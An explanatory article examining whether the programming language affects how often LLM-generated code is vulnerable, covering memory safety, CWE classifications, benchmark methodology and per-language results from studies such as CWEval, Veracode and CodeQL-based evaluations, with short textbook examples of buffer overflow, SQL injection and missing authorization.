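# Does the programming language change how often AI-generated code is vulnerable?

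## What a programming language can and cannot prevent

Large language models write a growing share of the world's software, in whatever programming language the user or project requires. Some of that code contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as handing over another customer's records or running the attacker's instructions. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) note in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* that early studies found about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot generated to be vulnerable. Newer models do better, but all seven model families they tested sometimes produced working code that was insecure.

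Programming languages differ in which flaws they prevent. For example, Python prevents an ordinary program from overwriting memory that does not belong to it, but C does not. The same model, given the same task, might therefore produce fewer vulnerabilities in one language than in another, depending on which kinds of flaws it writes and which of those the language can prevent.

### Three flaws and their labels

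Security researchers label flaws with two catalogues. A CVE identifier (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) refers to one specific vulnerability in one specific product. CVE-2022-46176, for instance, is a flaw in Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, which did not check the identity of servers it contacted over SSH. A CWE number (Common Weakness Enumeration) refers to the type of mistake behind a vulnerability. CWE grew out of an attempt to sort more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types, according to *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* by MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the list. Version 5.0, announced in October 2026 (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026), contains 956 weaknesses.

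Three of them will do as examples. The first is the classic buffer overflow, CWE-120. A C program reserves 16 bytes for a name and copies a visitor's input into them:

```c
char name[16];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The function `strcpy` copies a string until it reaches a zero byte, without checking the size of the destination. A string that is too long runs past the end of the destination array and overwrites the memory after it, which can include the address the current function will return to. An attacker who controls that address can decide what the program runs next, unless another defence stops this.

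SQL injection, CWE-89, involves no memory error at all. Here a Python program builds a database query by gluing strings together:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the query's condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns all the users. Sending the query and the name separately prevents this, because the database then never reads the name as part of the query.

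The third example is a missing permission check, CWE-862 or "missing authorization":

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
def invoice(number):
    return load_invoice(number)
```

A logic flaw is code that breaks a security rule without breaking any rule of the language. For example, a web application might let any visitor read somebody else's invoice by changing the number in the address bar. No compiler could detect this flaw, because nothing in the program specifies who may read which invoice. If the program were translated into Rust or Java, it would still compile and expose the same invoices.

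### Memory safety

Of these three flaws, most modern languages rule out only the buffer overflow by design. They do this through memory safety, the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory that it has allocated and initialised and that is still valid for that use. *Memory-Safety Challenge Considered Solved?* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual ways of breaking this guarantee: going past the end of a buffer, using a block of memory after freeing it, freeing it twice, and reading memory before it is initialised. Use after free is dangerous because another part of the program may already have received the same block. An attacker who controls the block's new contents then controls what the program reads through the old pointer.

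In C, all of these are undefined behaviour, meaning that the language standard places no requirements on what the program does next. C++ has the same problem but offers partial remedies. For example, `v.at(5)` on a standard vector checks the index and throws an exception if the element does not exist, but the shorter and more common `v[5]` is not required to check.

Java, Go, Python and JavaScript manage memory automatically. A garbage collector frees a block of memory only when nothing refers to it, which prevents use-after-free and double-free errors, and run-time checks catch out-of-range indexes. *Memory Errors and Memory Safety* (van Oorschot, 2023) explains that Java programmers handle references and never see memory addresses, and that the compiler rejects a program that reads a local variable before giving it a value. However, the run-time systems and libraries for these languages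 often contain C or C++ code, which can still have memory errors.

Rust provides the guarantee without a garbage collector. Every value has exactly one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the value through references: either any number of read-only references, or a single reference that can modify it, never both at the same time. The borrow checker is the part of the Rust compiler that enforces who owns each value and how long references to it may live. It rejects the following:

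```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{}", first);
```

Adding a fourth score may force the list to move to a larger block of memory, and `first` would then point into the old block, which the program has freed. The equivalent C++ compiles and may appear to work.

Rust's compiler does less than descriptions of the language tend to suggest. Programs often get an index from a file or a network request while running, so no compiler can check it in advance. Rust checks it at run time, as Java does. In van Oorschot's example, asking for element 8 of a vector with elements 0 to 7 triggers a panic, which normally ends the program.

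Rust also has a way out of its own rules. An unsafe block is a marked region of code in which the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for memory safety. The Rust Project's *Unsafe Rust* lists five things that it permits and ordinary Rust does not:

- following a raw pointer
- calling an unsafe function
- using a global variable that can change
- implementing an unsafe trait, a kind of interface that carries promises the compiler cannot verify
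- reading the fields of a union, a piece of memory with several possible types

Unsafe functions include every function in a C library, as the Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* notes. Inside an `unsafe` block, the borrow checker still checks ordinary references, but nothing checks where a raw pointer points. Klabnik's *You can't "turn off the borrow checker" in Rust* rebuts the widespread belief that the borrow checker is off inside the block.

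The boundary between safe and unsafe Rust has held up well in practice. Xu and colleagues examined 186 memory-safety bugs in real Rust projects, including every such bug with a CVE up to the end of 2020. All but one required unsafe code, and the exception was a compiler bug. The section on generated Rust covers how much unsafe code models write.

### Static types

These languages also differ in when they check types. A static type checker, often part of the compiler, rejects programs that use values in ways their declared types forbid, such as passing text to a function that expects a number. Java, Go and Rust have one built in. Python and JavaScript detect a mismatch only when the faulty line runs, if at all. TypeScript is JavaScript with type declarations. Its checker uses the declarations and then removes them, leaving plain JavaScript, so nothing verifies at run time that data from the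 network has its declared type.

Static types and memory safety do not always go together. A C compiler checks declared types, but van Oorschot describes the language as weakly typed because a program can store a value as one type and read it back as another. Python is memory safe even though it does not require static type checking.

| Language | Memory safety | Static type checking | Reading past the end of an array |
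|---|---|---|---|
| C | none | yes, with gaps | undefined behaviour |
| C++ | none, apart from some checked library calls | yes, with gaps | undefined behaviour, or an exception with `at()` |
| Rust | ownership rules at compile time, bounds checks at run time | yes | panic |
| Go | garbage collection and run-time checks | yes | panic |
| Java | garbage collection and run-time checks | yes, with some casts left to run time | exception |
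| Python | garbage collection and run-time checks | optional | exception |
| JavaScript | garbage collection and run-time checks | no | the value `undefined` |
| TypeScript | as JavaScript | yes, before the types disappear | as JavaScript |

Neither property helps much with the other two examples. In the SQL injection above, the query and the name are both text, so joining them is well typed. Van Oorschot makes the same point about web pages that run a script hidden in a visitor's input when they display it, describing input validation as a kind of type checking that happens above the level of the programming language. A library can let the language's type checker do some of this checking by giving trusted queries their own type, so that the checker rejects a plain string. This catches the mistake only if someone designed the library that way and the programmer used it.

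### How the language could change a model's vulnerability rate

There are four plausible routes from the choice of language to the number of vulnerabilities in a model's code.

The compiler may reject the flaw. A model that writes the `scores` program above gets an error message instead of a running program, and it or its user has to write something else. This works equally well for careless and careful models, since the rule does not depend on who wrote the code. The rule does not determine what the replacement looks like.

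A run-time check may turn the flaw into a crash. The mistake is still in the program, but it causes an outage instead of leaked passwords or hijacked control. That is a large improvement, though an outage may be all an attacker wants. Run-time behaviour can also differ between languages in ways that are easy to miss. When an ordinary signed integer grows too large, C leaves the result undefined, Java wraps round to a negative number, and Rust panics in test builds but by default wraps round in release builds, the ones that users get. Memory stays intact in Java and Rust, but an invoice total that has wrapped round is still wrong.

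The standard library may make the safe function the easy one to call. Go has two template packages with nearly the same interface, but only `html/template` neutralises scripts in the data it inserts into a web page. A program that uses `text/template` for the same job is open to attack. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude from 380,800 generated programs that models use the approach that the prompt or the library offers, and they advise developers to include secure functions in the model's context. If they are right, part of the apparent effect of language comes from defaults, which a team can change without switching languages.

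Finally, the model may be better at some languages because it has seen more or better code in them. This effect is the hardest to isolate. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human and generated code and reports 1.4 to 6.5 times as many vulnerable samples from models as from humans in Python and Java, but no such pattern in C. This is some evidence against the idea that plentiful training code makes output safer, since public Python and Java code is plentiful. It doesn't refute the idea, because models may compare well in C only because the human C programs were bad.

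How long a language's security advantage lasts depends on where it comes from. A compiler rule will apply to code from next year's models as it does to code from this year's, but an advantage that comes from a model's training may vanish or reverse with the next release.

### What the SANS Top 25 classification shows

*I Think This is the Beginning of a Beautiful Friendship* (Espinha Gasiba and Amburi, 2023), by two researchers at Siemens, is the most direct attempt to classify what each language prevents. It compared Rust with C, C++ and Java, drawing on published literature, interviews with security experts and a review of the available analysis tools. Among its criteria was the Top 25 Software Errors, a list of dangerous CWE types published by the training organisation SANS. *Rust for Secure Backend Development* (Chowdhury, Momin and Shahriyar, August 2026) reprinted the classification,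 criticised it and re-tested two of its entries.

The scheme has three grades. "Rare and difficult" means the language's design prevents the weakness unless the programmer uses unsafe code. "Safeguarded" means the protection is partial or depends on using the right library. "Unprotected" means the defence has to come from outside the language.

| Language | Rare and difficult | Safeguarded | Unprotected |
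|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 24% | 28% | 48% |
| Java | 20% | 28% | 52% |
| C++ | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Rust's 24% is six of the 25 weaknesses on the list: out-of-bounds write, out-of-bounds read, use after free, null pointer dereference, race condition, and buffer errors in general. Rust is unprotected against others, including cross-site scripting (the hidden script in a web page), path traversal (tricking a program into opening a file outside the intended folder), and missing authorization. SQL injection is classed as "safeguarded" because Rust's database libraries offer a safe way to pass values.

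The broad picture is credible: C does much worse than the other languages, and Rust and Java differ by one entry on this list. The exact percentages are less reliable. In the reprinted Java table, the individual marks add up to 4, 5 and 16 weaknesses (16%, 20% and 64%), which don't match the totals underneath. The reprinted Rust table has only 21 of the 25 rows, though it includes all six of the "rare and difficult" ones. Some of the grades are also hard to defend. Java gets the top grade for out-of-bounds writes but the middle grade for out-of-bounds reads, although the same bounds check stops both. It also gets the top grade for integer overflow, although van Oorschot says that Java programs remain susceptible to errors.

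The re-test adds little. For out-of-bounds writes, Chowdhury and colleagues assign to element 5 of a five-element array and correctly report that the Rust compiler rejects the code. The compiler can catch this error because the index is a constant in the source code. An attack supplies the index at run time, when the protection is the panic that van Oorschot describes. For race conditions, their Rust program is a counter with a correctly placed lock, so the fact that it compiles doesn't show that the compiler would reject an incorrect program.

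Rust rejects data races, in which two threads access the same memory at once without coordination and at least one of them writes. But race conditions also include other flaws, such as when a program checks a file before opening it and an attacker can swap the file between the two steps. Espinha Gasiba and Amburi's demonstration code includes a flaw of this type in Rust.

Chowdhury and colleagues also grade Python and Node.js, the usual way of running JavaScript on a server. They mark Node.js "unprotected" against all six weaknesses they consider, in the case of the memory errors because JavaScript programs can load native modules. Python programs can do that too, yet they give Python the top grade for what it does in "pure Python code". By the same rule, JavaScript belongs with Python, and Red Hot Cyber's *Cyber Security* (2025), a news summary of American government advice, lists it among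 the memory-safe languages. Chowdhury and colleagues also conclude that web frameworks in JavaScript and Python protect better than Rust against cross-site scripting and command injection. That may well be true, but neither weakness is among the six they compare.

A figure like "Rust prevents 24%" has a deeper problem because it counts CWE entries as equal units. MITRE's *2025 Key Insights* (2025) explains that entries range from very abstract to very specific, and the list mixes these levels. For example, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), a study of Copilot, points out that the general category of buffer errors, CWE-119, is the parent of both out-of-bounds write and out-of-bounds read. These three entries make up half of the six weaknesses that Rust prevents. Counting them as one would leave 4 out of 23, or 17%.

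The figure also depends on the choice of list. On MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), seven of the 25 entries are memory errors, so the same grading would give Rust 28%. MITRE also counts, for each entry, the CVEs in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The seven memory errors account for 39 of those 123 CVEs, or 32%. Memory errors still matter. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agency's review of 2024 and 2025 named them among the weaknesses behind a disproportionate share of real attacks. The others were injection, poor input validation, path traversal and broken access control, which a memory-safe language has no general way to prevent.

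The classification shows which flaws are possible in a language, but these percentages don't measure how often people or models write them. That depends heavily on the task, so the same table of grades is compatible with very different results from switching languages. In an invented example, a model writes 100 image decoders in C, and 30 are vulnerable, 27 of them only because of memory errors. Using safe Rust instead could reduce the 30 to about 3, provided the model makes no new mistakes. If the same model writes 100 invoice pages in Java and 30 are vulnerable because of missing permission checks, moving those pages to Rust would leave all 30 vulnerable.

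We learn the least about a model from the middle grade, "safeguarded." For SQL injection in Rust, this grade means that a safe call exists, but a model can still build the query by concatenating strings.

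## How studies count vulnerable code, and what distorts comparisons between languages

To measure how often a model writes insecure code, such as a query built by concatenating strings, researchers give it many small programming tasks, generate programs for each one and count those that are insecure. Some of their choices about how to count can reverse which of two languages appears more secure.

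### A typical experiment

The CWEval experiment by Santos de Moura and colleagues follows the usual steps. For each task, the model receives part of a source file containing a function's signature, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. The comment doesn't mention security, because users often don't mention it either. The model then writes the function's body.

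A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one program per task would be weak evidence. Santos de Moura and colleagues sampled 100 per task, mostly at a temperature of 0.8 (the setting that controls how much the answers vary). For most models, they also raised the answer length limit from 2,048 tokens (word fragments) to 65,536. Many newer models reason at length before writing code, and under the old limit some would have run out of space and been counted as failures.

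The next step is to filter out programs that fail functional tests, which run each program on ordinary inputs and check the results. Without this step, a function that does nothing would count as secure, and so would a login page that rejects every user. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) built 145 tasks from real CVEs and tried a program that refuses every request on each one. Six tasks needed stronger functional tests before all 145 rejected that program.

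Broken programs can also distort the security result. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave models warnings from a static analyser while they wrote web servers for BaxBench, a benchmark of backend applications. One warning was against listening on all network addresses, which the task required. The models followed it in 79 of 83 cases, typically producing servers that neither the functional tests nor the attacks could reach.

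The last step is deciding whether each program is vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran every program on an attack input and recorded the security result separately from the functional result. Other researchers use static analysers, model checkers, human reviewers or another language model, and these methods often give different verdicts on the same program.

### What static analysers miss

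A static analyser looks for known insecure patterns in source code without running it. According to *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), it takes few resources to run, gives the same answer every time and can cover paths through a program that no test exercises. It is also the usual choice in studies of generated code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, list nine such studies published at leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analysers, and six covered only Python.

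Static analysers miss many vulnerabilities. In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) gave GitHub Copilot 130 Python prompts, each built around one type of weakness, and checked whether the resulting program contained it. They found the weakness in 96 programs (73.84%) by reading the code themselves. CodeQL, GitHub's own analyser, flagged 24 (18.46%), even though they had adapted 36 of the prompts from examples in its documentation. Bandit, an analyser for Python, flagged 14 (10.77%).

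An analyser can flag about the right number of programs as vulnerable but be wrong about which ones. Firouzi and Ghafari's team reviewed 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o and found the targeted weakness in 39%. The analyser Semgrep flagged 40%, but it caught only 54% of the vulnerable programs, and almost half of its alarms were false. Its total was close only because the false alarms roughly offset the missed programs. CodeQL's errors didn't cancel out in this way. It flagged 20% of the programs and caught 34% of the vulnerable ones. The errors may cancel to different degrees in different languages, which would distort a comparison of their totals.

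*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CodeQL rule for unsafe URL checks in Python, which looks for the operations `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. The rule misses programs that make the same mistake in a slightly different way, and it flags one program that checks the URL correctly.

Could researchers just correct for the misses? Not with a single factor, because the share that analysers catch varies enormously:

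- In Yu and colleagues' experiment, static analysis caught 60% of the working programs that an exploit had broken.
- Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit together caught only 4.2% to 5.6% of the working but insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, a Python benchmark.
- On RiskyPy, another Python benchmark, the same two tools caught 80% to 94%, but its creators had kept only tasks on which the tools raised alarms.

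Yu and colleagues' queries missed 40% of the exploitable generated programs, but only 17% of the vulnerable versions of the original human-written code behind each task. The queries may be better at detecting flaws that people have already reported than new variations on them.

### Exploit tests, model checkers and reviewers

An exploit test runs the generated program on an attack input and records whether the attack succeeds. A successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but a program that resists it may still be vulnerable to a different attack or contain an unrelated flaw that nobody tested for. Yu and colleagues wrote three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, for example by encoding the malicious input differently, and these succeeded against 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original.

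Exploit tests can be wrong, so Yu and colleagues checked theirs in several ways. Each exploit had to succeed against the vulnerable code and fail against the patched version. To check that the tests didn't accept only the official patch, a reviewer who had not yet seen it wrote another secure version, which passed the functional tests and resisted the exploit in 143 of 145 tasks.

The result of a comparison between languages can depend on what the test counts as a successful attack. The same attack can make a C program leak data and the equivalent Rust program panic. Both programs fail if the test counts crashes as well as leaks, but only the C program fails if it counts leaks alone. Either rule is defensible, but a study needs to state which one it uses and apply it to every language.

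Bounded model checking, a more exhaustive method, translates the program into logical formulas and searches for any input that breaks a stated rule, such as never reading outside an array, within a limited number of loop iterations. It can miss errors that take more iterations to appear, and it may report an input that no attacker could supply. In the largest study of this kind, cited by Santos de Moura and colleagues, Tihanyi and colleagues checked 331,000 compilable C programs from nine models and found at least 62.07% vulnerable. That figure has no counterpart in Python, because many of the rules concern errors that ordinary Python programs cannot make. The rules also do not cover missing permission checks.

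Even the results of manual review depend on the reviewer. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers whether each of 50 programs was secure, and they agreed on 33. One considered 30 programs secure and the other only 17, so the same model would have had a vulnerability rate of 40% with one reviewer and 66% with the other. Firouzi and Ghafari report much better agreement, with a kappa of 0.94 compared with 0.36 for the two engineers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Their reviewers had the easier task of looking for one named weakness in each program.

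Language models are increasingly used to review code for vulnerabilities too. The model that Lunghi and colleagues used agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%, more often than the engineers agreed with each other. That makes it about as good as a human reviewer here, though the engineers' disagreement suggests this is a low standard. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* warns that these models' verdicts vary widely with the prompt and the context.

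For comparing languages, I would trust exploit tests most, mainly because they measure the same outcome however the program is written.

### CWEval and its formulas

CWEval, the benchmark that Peng and colleagues built and Santos de Moura and colleagues reused, uses exploit tests. It has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Eleven of the tasks exist only in C and concern memory errors. CWEval has no tasks in Rust, Java or TypeScript, so it can't show how Rust's borrow checker affects the security of generated code, or whether TypeScript's static types make generated code safer than JavaScript.

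Each task requires a single function and avoids third-party libraries where possible, which makes it easier to translate. A language model drafted each translation, and Peng and colleagues corrected it by hand. Every task has separate functional and security tests. The security tests check what the attack would affect: running time for inputs meant to exhaust the machine, memory accesses for C, and the state of the data for SQL injection.

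Every task also comes with at least two reference solutions. One passes all the tests, which shows that a secure solution exists. Another passes the functional tests but fails a security test, which shows that a program can function correctly and still be vulnerable.

For each task, the scores use the number of programs generated (*n*), the number that pass the functional tests (*p*), and the number that pass both the functional and the security tests (*b*). C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*.

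```
func@k     = average over all tasks of  1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)
func-sec@k = average over all tasks of  1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) / p
```

The fraction in the first line is the probability that *k* programs drawn at random all fail the functional tests. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one works. The second line likewise gives the probability that at least one is both working and secure. The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that fail the security test. In that rate, *p* and *b* are totals over a group of tasks, such as all those in one language.

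With *k* = 1, the formulas reduce to simple proportions. In a made-up example where 80 of 100 programs work and 50 of those 80 are also secure, func@1 is 80%, func-sec@1 is 50%, and the conditional vulnerability rate is 30/80, or 37.5%.

Larger values of *k* can make results look misleadingly good. If only 5 of 100 programs for a task are both working and secure, func-sec@1 is 5%, but func-sec@50 is 97%, because a draw of 50 programs almost always includes at least one of the five. The larger draw helps a user who can tell which program is secure, but someone who takes the first one that works needs the figures for *k* = 1.

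### The choice of denominator

In another invented example, a model writes 100 programs in Rust and 100 in Python for the same tasks:

| | Rust | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 100 | 100 |
| Working | 60 | 90 |
| Working but insecure | 15 | 18 |
| Insecure, as a share of all programs | 15% | 18% |
| Insecure, as a share of working programs | 25% | 20% |
| Working and secure, as a share of all programs | 45% | 72% |

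Rust looks more secure than other languages when insecure programs are counted as a share of all generated programs, but less secure when they are counted as a share of working programs. Both shares are calculated correctly, but the first is low partly because fewer of the Rust programs work.

This happens with real data as well. Peng and colleagues tested SafeCoder, a method of training models to write secure code, on CodeLlama. The share of all programs that worked but were insecure fell from 17% to 8%, but the share that worked at all also fell, from 31% to 15%. The conditional vulnerability rate therefore fell only from 55% to 52%.

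The conditional rate is usually more relevant in practice, because people discard programs that don't work and ask again. But it can bias comparisons between languages. If a model can solve only the easy tasks in Rust but also solves the hard ones in Python, the comparison is between easy Rust programs and a mix of easy and hard Python programs. Comparing only the tasks that the model solves in both languages reduces this problem, but leaves out the hard tasks.

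### The mix of tasks

Suppose a model is equally good in two languages: in both, 50% of its programs for injection tasks are vulnerable, and 10% of those for cryptography tasks. One language's benchmark has 80% injection tasks and 20% cryptography tasks, and the other's has the reverse. The overall rates (again invented) are:

```
0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%
0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%
```

The first language appears more than twice as dangerous, although the model makes the same mistakes in both. Firouzi and Ghafari found that the mix of CWEs differs between benchmarks, so comparing a Python result from one paper with a C result from another can mislead in the same way.

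Even a multilingual benchmark can test different languages on different tasks. Only 15 of CWEval's 31 CWEs have tasks in all five languages, according to Santos de Moura and colleagues. Unsafe deserialization, for example, has tasks only in Python and JavaScript. An average over all tasks therefore mixes differences between languages with differences between tasks. Reporting each CWE separately avoids this, but several CWEs have only one or two tasks, so the effect of an unusual task can easily be mistaken for an effect of the language.

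### Unequal analyser coverage

Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, used the same prompts for C, Java and Python so that differences in the mix of tasks would not distort the comparison. They started with 150 prompts, made 4,320 variants by deleting a phrase at a time, and gave them to three open models. CodeQL flagged 0.78% of the C programs, 8.82% of the Java programs and 40.95% of the Python programs.

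Taken literally, the CodeQL figures from Cicalese and colleagues would make C about fifty times safer than Python, which is hard to believe of a language without memory safety. In exploit tests on CWEval, by contrast, C was the worst language for most models. Cicalese and colleagues suggest that the languages expose different kinds of weakness and that the programs differ in complexity. But they didn't measure how many flaws CodeQL missed in each language, so their figures can't show whether the C code was safer or CodeQL missed more of its flaws. They also ran no functional tests, so a C program that did nothing useful could count as secure.

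An analyser can make code in one language look more vulnerable than code in another simply because it catches more of the flaws in that language. Suppose 30% of programs in each of two languages are vulnerable. If the analyser catches 60% of the vulnerable programs in one language and 20% in the other, it will report rates of 18% and 6%, even with no false alarms.

Rust is especially exposed to this problem because its analysis tools are new. GitHub's *CodeQL CWE coverage* has a separate list of covered weaknesses for each language. In June 2025, CodeQL ran 476 security queries by default, but its Rust support was still a preview (GitHub, *CodeQL 2.22.1*, 2025). Rust analysis became generally available that October (GitHub, *CodeQL 2.23.3 adds a new Rust query*, 2025), and a query for cross-site scripting in Rust followed only in December (GitHub, 2025). Before then, scans of Rust web applications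 with the standard queries would have had no rule dedicated to cross-site scripting, one of the most common web vulnerabilities.

Results depend on the analyser used, even within one language. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) ran the analysers CodeQL and Snyk Code on the same generated C and C++ programs and got different results, which it attributes to the analysers' different query sets.

Some programs are never analysed. CodeQL analysed every Python program in Cicalese and colleagues' main set and 98.63% of the C programs, but only 86.81% of the Java programs. (They call the 86.81% a failure rate in their text, but the counts in their table show that it is the share analysed.) They think Java's share is lower probably because its compilation requirements are stricter. If the programs that fail to build are also more likely to be vulnerable, leaving them out makes Java look safer than it is.

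### Code length and contamination

Counting flaws per line makes verbose languages look safer, because the same task can take many more lines in one language than in another. Suppose 100 Python programs of 40 lines each contain 20 flaws in total, and 100 C programs of 100 lines each contain 30. C has more flaws per program (0.3 against 0.2) but fewer per thousand lines (3 against 5). The number per program is more useful to somebody choosing a language, since they need one working program however long it is.

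Cicalese and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable if CodeQL found any weakness in it, whereas Siddiq and Santos counted only the weakness that the prompt targeted. A longer program, or one that uses more libraries, is more likely to count as vulnerable under the broader rule.

Benchmark contamination means that a model has seen the test material during training. Siddiq and Santos took many of their prompts from public documentation, which often shows the insecure code next to the corrected version. Remembering the correction can raise a model's score, and remembering the insecure version can lower it, without any change in how securely the model writes code in general. Contamination will affect an old Python benchmark more than a fresh translation of it into Rust, and this alone could create a difference between the two languages' results.

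The evidence so far suggests the effect can be small. Yu and colleagues rewrote the code around 40 of their tasks without changing what it did, and the share of secure, working programs changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. This result covers only one benchmark, and rewriting the code may not stop a model from recognising a well-known vulnerability. *SECODEPLT* builds this precaution into its benchmark by generating new variants of checked tasks in Python, C/C++ and Java, each with tests that run the code.

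### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would give the same model the same tasks in every language, with equally helpful prompts and libraries. Each task would have a secure and an insecure reference solution in each language, to show that the exploit test works in that language. The tests would use one definition of a successful attack and report crashes separately from attacks that leak data or take control of the program. Static analysis could help find flaws that the exploits miss, if researchers measured its error rate in each language.

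Studies should report how many programs were generated, how many compile, how many work, and how many are both working and secure. Readers could then calculate whichever rate they need, overall and for each type of weakness. For Rust in particular, it would help to report results for the model's first attempt and again after it revises the code using the compiler's errors.

Building such a benchmark takes much more work than running CodeQL on a folder of generated programs. Yu and colleagues needed ten security experts and got only 145 tasks from 1,236 CVE records, partly because old software is hard to build and many published exploits don't reproduce.

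## Vulnerability rates reported for each language

Almost all studies that give one vulnerability rate per language use static analysers, and their results differ on which language is worst. Java, JavaScript, C and Python each had the highest rate in at least one study, and the average rate for Python ranges from about 2% in one study to 68% in another.

### Java in Veracode's tests

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* covers more than 100 models. Veracode wrote 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptographic algorithms, and log injection, in which an attacker inserts false entries into a program's log. Each task is a function with a gap and a comment describing what the missing code should do. The comment doesn't mention security, and the model can fill the gap securely or insecurely. Veracode, which sells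 code-scanning software, judged the completed code with its own scanner.

Veracode's *We Asked 100+ AI Models to Write Code* (2025) reports that 72% of programs failed in Java, 45% in C#, 43% in JavaScript and 38% in Python. It gives an overall failure rate of 45%, although the rates for the four languages average about 49%.

Memory safety and static types can't explain Java's result, because C# also has both and its failure rate differs from Java's by 27 points.

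Pass rates varied even more by type of weakness than by language. On average, the models passed 86% of the cryptography tasks and 80% of the SQL injection tasks, but only 14% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 12% of the log injection tasks. Veracode explains that the safe database call is the right choice whatever the data, but preventing the other two injection weaknesses depends on which variables hold text from an attacker, and a model can't determine that from a single function.

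Models fail most of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks regardless of language, so Java can't do much worse than the other three languages on those tasks. The published averages imply that at least two thirds of the gap between Java and the others comes from SQL injection and cryptography, for which Java's standard library has safe calls.

Veracode suspects that training data raised Java's rate. Programmers were already using Java on servers before SQL injection became a recognised vulnerability, so public Java code may contain more old, insecure examples. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A few unusual tasks could also have raised the rate, since it is based on only 20 tasks, and running the same tasks on a hundred models doesn't make them more representative.

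Veracode ran no functional tests, but it checked a small sample by hand and found extremely few programs that were secure only because they didn't do what was asked.

### What CodeQL flags in JavaScript, Java and Go

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) found JavaScript at the bottom instead of Java in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*. They started with ten incomplete Python programs, most of them small web applications, each built around one weakness. They rewrote these by hand in JavaScript, Java and Go, using a common web framework or library for each language. Five models completed each program ten times, producing 2,000 programs, which CodeQL checked for weaknesses of any type. The table shows the share of programs with at least one finding.

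| Model | JavaScript | Java | Python | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 87% | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83% | 76% | 77% | 59% |
| o4-mini | 89% | 73% | 52% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 84% | 73% | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average | 87% | 76% | 68% | 49% |

These rates are very high, but the findings behind them make them less alarming. The largest category in both JavaScript (44% of findings) and Java (43%) is "untrusted data to external API", which CodeQL reports when text from a visitor reaches a library function. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues print one example in each language. In both, the line with this finding passes a username or an email address to the database separately from the query, which is the standard defence against SQL injection. A reviewer might still want the program to check the email address's format, but this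 finding alone is a poor reason to call a program vulnerable.

Another 19% of the JavaScript findings concern the lack of a rate limit, which lets a visitor send thousands of requests. It isn't among the leading findings in the other three languages, although a Python login page without a limit has the same problem.

Hard-coded passwords make up 28% of the Java findings and 18% of those in JavaScript and Go. Many are placeholders such as "yourpassword", which the model wrote because the program had to connect to a database and the task supplied no password. The program can't connect until somebody replaces the placeholder, but it becomes a risk if they put the actual password in the code and publish it.

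Without these findings, the JavaScript and Java rates would fall by an unknown amount, because many programs had several weaknesses at once.

Go did best with every model. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues suggest that models have seen less Go code and therefore fewer insecure examples. CodeQL may also have missed more weaknesses in Go than in the other languages. It missed some in the Go programs, so they wrote a script that searches for path traversal, weak hashing and unsafe deserialization. The script would not detect other types of weakness, though the first author also checked the code by hand. Some of the Go programs with no detected weaknesses may not work, since DeepSeek's original Go code passed only 67% of the functional tests.

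### C and C++ against Java and Python

Two related studies include languages without memory safety. Kharma, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code*, gave five models from 2024 the same 200 tasks in C, C++, Java and Python. About half of the tasks concern security, and many are ordinary exercises in sorting, parsing or arithmetic. Two engineers spent more than 800 hours on functional tests for the 4,000 programs. The models' average test scores were 89% to 92% in Python and 73% to 84% in C.

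The security findings come from SonarQube, another static analyser, and its reported vulnerabilities were all checked by hand. Python and Java had fewer findings than C and C++. The most common finding in Java was RSA encryption without a secure padding scheme, followed by hard-coded passwords and certificates that the program didn't check properly. Python had the RSA problem less often, and it also had hard-coded passwords and some cross-site scripting. In C++, weak encryption and poor certificate checks were prominent. The models also tended to use outdated methods, particularly in C++, and didn't use security features that recent versions of Java provide.

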